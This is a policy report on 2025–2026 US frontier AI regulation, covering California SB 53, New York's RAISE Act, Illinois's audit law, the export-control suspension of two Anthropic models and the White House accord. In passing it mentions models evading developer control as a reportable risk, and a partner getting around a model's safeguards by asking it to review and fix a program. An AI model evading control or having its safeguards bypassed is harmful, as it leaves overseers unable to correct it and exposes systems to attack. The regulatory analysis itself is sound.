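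The public cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders have little evidence of how well the reporting system works.

The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by the same date. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its published accounts, but usually only the developer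 knows how much compute it used for training. The department could recommend a test based on what models can do, but this would be harder to apply before training starts.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The original version of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol on a state register and allowed the public to report misconduct by them.

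Both bills address the possible shortage of qualified auditors that led lawmakers to postpone SB 53's audits to 2030 before dropping them. In July 2025 the Assembly committee noted that this concern had come up with several bills, including AB 1405, and argued that government should help a useful market grow where demand alone would not create one. A state system for recognising assessors could help this market grow, and would make it easier to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one. But SB 53 as signed in 2025 only requires large developers to describe how they use assessors, and does not require any developer to hire one.

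### A gutted bill or a base to build on

The Assembly committee's own analyses support the case that lawmakers gutted SB 53. In July 2025, the committee called independent audits "essential" to the bill's overarching aim. In September, it reported that the audits had been removed and described the remaining penalties as much more lenient than those of SB 1047. The working group had wanted companies to be both trusted and verified, but lawmakers removed most of the verification. The losses are larger when compared with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that remained unreasonably dangerous.

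Supporters can answer that the choice in 2025 was between this law and none, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill. Anthropic argued in its letter that without a legal requirement, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Lawmakers anticipate in the act that more legislation will follow if smaller developers become dangerous, and the yearly review gives them a regular occasion to consider changes. Companies must now keep a written framework, which is the document an auditor would need.

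Both views are right about different parts of the law. SB 53 is a reasonable base for audits, because the legislature could restore the July 2025 audit clause without changing the rest of the law. It is a poor base for licensing or stop orders, which would need an agency with technical staff and the power to refuse approval. California has not begun to build such an agency.

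## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially resembled SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, but now resembles SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced almost all of the text and delayed the law until 1 January 2027. The amended law no longer bans the release of dangerous models, but it puts the largest developers under an office in the state's bank regulator and charges them for the cost. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that also requires independent audits.

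### The bill that passed in June 2025

The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), selected companies by how much they had spent on computing. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train them. A company with no revenue that met these thresholds would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

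The definition also included models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would still have been far below the $100 million total. The clause therefore mattered mostly for the leading companies, whose smaller models the rules would otherwise not have covered.

A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that committed what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included the company's own use of a model, such as to run its data centres, but not use for development, testing or legal compliance.

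As under SB 1047, no official had to approve a release. The developer judged the risk, and if the Attorney General disagreed, she could ask a court for an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the report and show the Attorney General the full one on request. It would also have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and made newcomers publish a safety protocol before training their first frontier model. The maximum fine was 5% of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation, so a developer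 that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation. Before the June vote, lawmakers dropped the audits, the employee protections and the newcomers' duty, and set a new limit on fines that reduced the maximum in that example to $10 million.

### A signature with conditions

New York governors often sign a bill they partly dislike in return for the legislature's promise to change it through a chapter amendment. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Polk describes the agreed amendments as a condition of her approval.

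In December, Governor Hochul signed the June bill, with its release ban and $10 million fines, while her press release described a law with fines of $1 million and $3 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a lawyers' analysis of the agreement, warned that the statute "as literally enacted" still used computing cost to determine which companies it covered. It predicted that the amendment would add a revenue test and an oversight office to the existing duties. Instead, the amendment repealed and replaced the law's main article.

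According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment reached the legislature on 6 January and passed its second chamber on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. By then the December text's 90-day waiting period had ended, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists that text as in force from 19 March. If so, New York banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for eight days, though nobody appears to have enforced the ban.

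### What New York removed to match California

The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk. Most of its duties also match SB 53's, including the published framework on ten subjects and the transparency report for each new model.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
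|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on release | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
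| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Employee protections | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing cost, or 15% for a repeat | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Disclosure statement and levy | None | None | Both |

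Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is fair for the publication requirements, but the amendments removed the release ban, which was the only limit on what a developer could sell. They also removed the duty to keep records that would allow tests to be repeated. A separate New York statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, so she might still get an order against a developer that kept ignoring its own framework, but she could no longer stop a release simply because the model was too dangerous.

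The change from spending to revenue also helps well-funded companies with few sales. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on computing and earned $50 million would have been subject to every duty in the December text. Under the final text, it would only have to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. It would also be exempt from the Attorney General's fines, which cover only large frontier developers.

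The amendment made some rules stricter. It replaced "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, with "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 and includes a model evading its developer's control. The December text did not cover developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, but they now have at least the basic duties. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. New York did not copy California's whistleblower protections.

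The final text defines an incident much more narrowly than the December text did. Under the December text, a developer had to report a model acting on its own initiative, a theft of weights or a critical failure of controls if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final text copies SB 53's definition, which generally excludes thefts and losses of control that injure nobody. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would very probably have been reportable under the December text but might not be under the final one.

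New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it must report on time even if its investigation has barely begun. It can correct the report later. Because New York adopted California's definition of an incident, the shorter deadline will apply to very few events.

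### An office inside the bank regulator

The RAISE Act differs most from California's SB 53 in which agency is in charge. SB 53 reports go to California's disaster agency, which cannot make general rules for developers. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), administers the RAISE Act. The department supervises banks and insurers, and Alston & Bird points out that it can now regulate large AI developers outside the financial industry.

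The choice makes some sense because the department already has a cybersecurity regulation that requires financial companies to report many incidents within 72 hours. Its staff therefore know how to handle urgent reports from reluctant companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity. But the department lacks long experience of testing frontier models, which is a more serious gap than any unfamiliarity with the industry's paperwork.

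The office can make the rules it needs to carry out the act. It may also consider requiring more reports or publications, such as an account of what a developer did after an incident. The office could plausibly require developers to report serious losses of control in which nobody was hurt, because the act lets it add reporting requirements that improve safety and transparency. This could partly make up for the narrower definition. A regulation restoring the release ban would probably fail, since lawmakers deliberately removed the ban and the act's examples of extra requirements all concern information.

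The office can also share confidential reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would suit the reports on internal use, because laboratories often run their most advanced models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. However, the act doesn't require the office to share the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

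### The disclosure statement

The act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. This is in substance a registration requirement, although it reads like a licence. No official has to approve the statement, and the act gives the office no power to refuse a complete one, attach safety conditions or cancel it after an accident.

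The statement has to include:

- the developer's names, its main address and the address of each New York office;
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of at least 5%, now or in the past five years;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A publicly traded company lists only owners with a stake of at least 50%, and most will have none to list. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts.

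None of the listed items concerns a model or a planned training run. Under Biden's reporting scheme, officials could have learned about a training run months before it began. From New York's statement, they would learn who owns the company. The office can ask for more, since it decides the form and the information required. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could train and test a model in other states before the act applied to it.

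A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year would cost $365,000, which a company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in every six and a half hours. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would charge at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in its testing programme. Wiley read the RAISE Act as also allowing the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million for a missing disclosure statement, which is plausible because the penalties the Attorney General can seek cover failures to transmit a required document. The daily penalty clause also contains a slip, since it applies to anyone using a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A developer's lawyers would raise this, but a court would probably overlook it.

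The penalty is too small to make filing a real condition of doing business in New York, since a developer could easily afford to pay it and sell there without filing. Large companies will probably file anyway, because filing is easy and their absence from the public list would be embarrassing. The rule could matter more later, since a legislature that wanted a licensing system could add grounds for refusing or cancelling the statements that companies already have to file.

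### Who pays for the office

Large frontier developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. The Federal Reserve charges the largest bank holding companies in a similar way, and the department already charges the banks and insurers it regulates. SB 53, the Romney group's framework and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill have no equivalent.

The act does not say how to calculate the shares. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. If ten companies split that equally, each would pay about $1 million. That would be a noticeable cost for a company with $600 million in revenue, at about 0.17% of its sales, but trivial for one with $30 billion. If the department split the cost in proportion to revenue, the larger company would pay 50 times as much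 as the smaller. But a revenue formula would also charge Google's parent for its advertising business, most of which is unrelated to frontier models. Training compute would be a fairer measure of how much supervision a developer needs, although the office would have to rely on the companies' own figures.

The levy gives the office some protection from budget cuts, since a cut would save taxpayers almost nothing. But a company that pays its supervisor may expect influence over it, which is a familiar worry in banking. New York reduces this risk by making payment compulsory, so a developer cannot punish the office for being strict by paying a different regulator instead.

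New York has copied the way bank supervision is funded but left out most of the supervision. Bank fees pay for examiners who read confidential records and question managers. The RAISE Act lets the office receive reports, make rules and penalise missing statements, but it does not mention examinations or give officials a right to inspect a model.

### Rules, staff and filings by late 2026

On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With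 NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the radio station WRFA. The state had not given a final headcount.

The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would deal with companies that failed to register.

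On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Her office needs the unit because only the attorney general can seek the larger fines.

By the end of November the department had issued instructions but apparently no formal regulations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that summaries of internal-use assessments are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The first full quarter under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summaries should arrive by 30 April. A developer can follow a different schedule only if the office agrees, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. The act requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to send.

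No list of registered developers appears to have been public a month before the deadline, and the law requires no incident reports until it takes effect. The office's first annual report will not appear until 2028. Until then, the public list will be the easiest way for outsiders to see whether companies are complying.

A new research centre at Binghamton University, launched alongside the portal with $55 million in donations and capital, may provide some technical help. The Paypers reports that it will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and review companies' frameworks with the office. This is promising because it could provide the state with engineers as well as lawyers. But the RAISE Act doesn't give the centre a right to test companies' models, so developers may decide how much access it gets.

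Hochul has also suggested that the state might look into an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous system. The office could probably use its existing powers to ask developers to describe their shutdown procedures, but requiring them to install a kill switch would almost certainly need a new law.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit requirement as the act's main advance over the California and New York laws. The requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

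Most of the Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027, but audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York's abandoned audit clause of March 2025 had the same 90-day rule. Illinois also adopted New York's disclosure statement and its proportional fees to cover the cost of running the law. Fines under the Illinois act can reach $3 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can seek them.

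Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on compliance with the act's framework requirements, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes it more broadly, as covering compliance with the law. On either reading, the auditor would check whether a company does what it committed to in its framework. If the company committed to outside testing before every major release, the auditor would ask for evidence that each test took place. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

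That improves on self-reporting, but it does not test whether the model is safe. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive a clean audit. Auditors would also have to interpret vague wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's ambiguous sentence required the extra safeguards, but the decision would at least have come from someone outside the company with access to more than its public documents.

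Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the act's rules on the auditor's competence, independence and conflicts of interest. These rules matter because the developer hires the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the developer. Banks also hire the accountants who audit them, but government examiners check the banks directly as well. Illinois has no such examiners for AI, so the quality of the audits will depend heavily on how strictly the state enforces the independence rules.

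The act sets rules for publishing the audit report, who can access its results and how long they must be kept (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Publication lets customers, journalists and other states read the findings, although a heavily redacted report would be of limited use. Employees also get an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates, and the company's directors must receive a summary every quarter.

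The bill had broad support from both parties. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, gives the votes as 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency all raised concerns, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers responded by clarifying who could conduct audits, what the audits should include and how to protect companies' secrets. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. An amendment that answered a company's concerns does not prove that the company opposed the bill or later backed it.

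The auditing industry has about 18 months from signature to the first audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed more than four years, before lawmakers removed its audits. Eighteen months is short for a field without agreed standards, but there are few clients, and a legal duty to hire auditors gives firms a much better reason to train them than the voluntary market did. The assessors that California chose to recognise in September 2026 could supply some of these auditors.

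Illinois, New York and California all require large developers to publish a framework, and most companies will probably use the same document in all three states. If an Illinois auditor reports that a developer broke a promise in that document, the attorneys general of New York and California could use the finding as evidence in their own cases.

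## Case-by-case federal controls and the proposed self-regulatory body, 2026

While states were writing laws for every large developer, the federal government dealt with developers one at a time. Until April 2026, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, the Trump administration had dismissed national security worries about AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws. Its approach began to change that month, when Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. By the end of June, the administration had ordered a voluntary testing scheme and made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days, all without a new law from Congress.

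### From drug-style approval to voluntary tests

The New York Times reported on 4 May that the White House was considering an executive order on safety tests for new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites that story and adds, from two sources of its own, that the White House's cyber office was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. One source said this work had begun before Mythos, so the model may have sped up an existing plan.

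Officials disagreed about how much power to take. The options included a formal government review, but some officials wanted only to see new models first, without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went much further and described a deployment licence modelled on Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval. He told Fox Business that companies should release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

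President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

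Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The director designates models instead of companies, and there is no compute or revenue threshold. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

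A developer that joins the scheme can give the government up to 30 days to test a covered model before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that hospitals, utilities and others could repair their systems before the model was released more widely. A developer that does not join faces no penalty. The test does not cover biological weapons.

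The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new money. Collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in federal computer systems would give hackers a new target.

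The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, concluded that this "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but that the order also builds the government test a mandatory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is a fair reading, and a working test of models' hacking ability would also answer part of the measurement objection to licensing.

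The disclaimer limited only what officials could do under that one section. The order expressly left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and went to far fewer customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When a Fable 5 user asks about certain subjects, including hacking and biology, an older model answers instead.

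At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing an export control on both models. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either one, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

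#### The disputed reason

The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown it could get around Fable's safeguards, which Sacks said made a cyber weapon usable. (The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power.) Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused.

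Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes something much smaller, a trick that consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of the trick. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Anthropic accepted that no company can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and argued that if one narrow success justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model.

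Three days later, Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the facts unclear. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the flaw sound trivial. But the government's account is also hard to accept in full, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Politics further weakened the government's credibility. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute, and Anthropic was suing over the designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions.

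#### The legal basis

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to another article on Just Security. Before June 2026, the department was not known to have used one on a frontier model.

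Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, revealing the two provisions that Commerce relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown wrote that the reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign spies some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the military intelligence provision to impose the same permission requirement on every foreigner in the world.

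It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is legally the same as sending it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

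One of Commerce's two possible answers was that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It argues that the possibility of copying a model should not make the model a controlled export either.

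The second answer, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some of the model's replies could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to build an attack tool. That theory is more promising, but it supports blocking only the dangerous replies. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such replies, which was the fact in dispute.

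A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court had little need to rule quickly.

#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards, because the government could vet the few organisations using Mythos but not the general public. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s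 Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. The last promise could matter beyond the dispute because it gives officials a say in models that did not exist yet. Lutnick said in a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But the president had signed an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any such approval.

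#### Licensing without rules

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" with no due process for the company. Rozenshtein wrote of a "standardless export letter". Both wanted Congress to write a proper law, and neither objected in principle to federal control of dangerous models. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The Cato Institute (2026) worried more about the power itself, and about officials using it to retaliate against a company whose product people use to express themselves.

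On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions that show most clearly which rules were missing. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what criteria Anthropic had to meet to get the restrictions lifted, who would decide and by when. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had shown Anthropic its evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. The Romney group's bill of December 2024 would at least have settled who decides and by when.

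The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process in the export-control statute. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. The lack of review is surprising for a cyber threat, since the order of 2 June had given the technical judgement to the National Security Agency.

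In the government's defence, if the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, officials could not wait months for a rule while hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and Congress had given them no better tool. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it would be stronger if the power came with a time limit and a quick review by someone outside the department. Existing law could have provided both if Congress had written it with AI models in mind. By then, Congress was considering statutory stop orders in the FRONTIER Act.

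### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Another approach is to let the industry write its own rules under government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Press reports attributed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a version in which an industry body would screen AI models and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market.

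FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA sets qualifying exams for people who sell investments, writes rules of conduct, inspects firms and punishes violations with fines, suspensions or expulsion. An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work, so it does not depend on Congress for an annual budget.

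The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules, usually after publishing them for comment, and it hears appeals. For example, if a broker pushes retired customers into risky investments to earn higher commissions, FINRA's examiners can find the trades, its enforcement staff can bring a case, and a hearing panel decides it. The broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

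An AI body with the same powers would be closer to bank supervision than anything California or New York has enacted, because it would have industry funding, a way to stop a company, and examiners with access. It could also pay engineers more than a government department can, which would help with the shortage of expertise that has been a problem for every licensing proposal since 2023.

FINRA works because a statute makes membership compulsory. The SEC has authority over securities, exchanges and brokers, but it almost certainly could not order a company to submit a language model for screening. Without an act of Congress, an AI body would have to rely on voluntary members, and a developer that disliked a decision could leave.

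The small number of firms is also a problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single broker can dominate it. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies were above its reporting thresholds. If a body of that size found a dangerous flaw in one member's model, nearly all the firms funding it would be competitors, investors or suppliers of that member. The June episode reportedly began with a warning from Amazon, which had two of these relationships. An independent board would reduce the conflict of interest, but the technical staff would still come largely from the same few companies.

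Courts might also limit what a private body could do alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could probably not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because private parties may not use that kind of government power without supervision. An AI body that ordered a developer to hold back a model would face the same objection. The SEC would then have to review a judgement about hacking or pathogens, which it has little expertise in, so an agency with technical staff would be a better supervisor.

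In September, the White House announced an accord under which companies meet to agree on standards, but it did not adopt the proposal for a self-regulatory body. The accord created no membership body and gave the SEC no role.

### The White House accord of 29 September

President Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI models and the computing to run them, did not sign. At the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and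 industry accord* (2026).

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company commits to:

- monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
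- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord's first commitment covers training, and in that respect the accord reaches further than a licence at release. The third resembles the Illinois audit, and neither assesses whether a company's controls are strict enough. Illinois at least sets rules on who may audit, while Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The reports go to the company's own board.

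Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that skipped the audit would break only a promise to the president. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until then, the best chance of enforcement is probably through California law. If a signatory included the audit promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking it. The accord does not call for companies to include the promise in their frameworks.

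Auditors have criticized the audit commitment too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article of 6 November, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one because a company that can choose any evaluator and any method can choose easy ones.

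Apart from October's demand that companies disclose security incidents, the follow-up so far has been organisational. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as part of a light approach after the scrutiny of June. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

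## The FRONTIER Act and its three tiers of developer

The Commerce Department had to use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because Congress had never given it the power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would create that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It sorts frontier developers into three tiers and would make the largest pay a government-licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. It would also override many of the duties that California, New York and Illinois have put on the same companies.

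### Who falls into each tier

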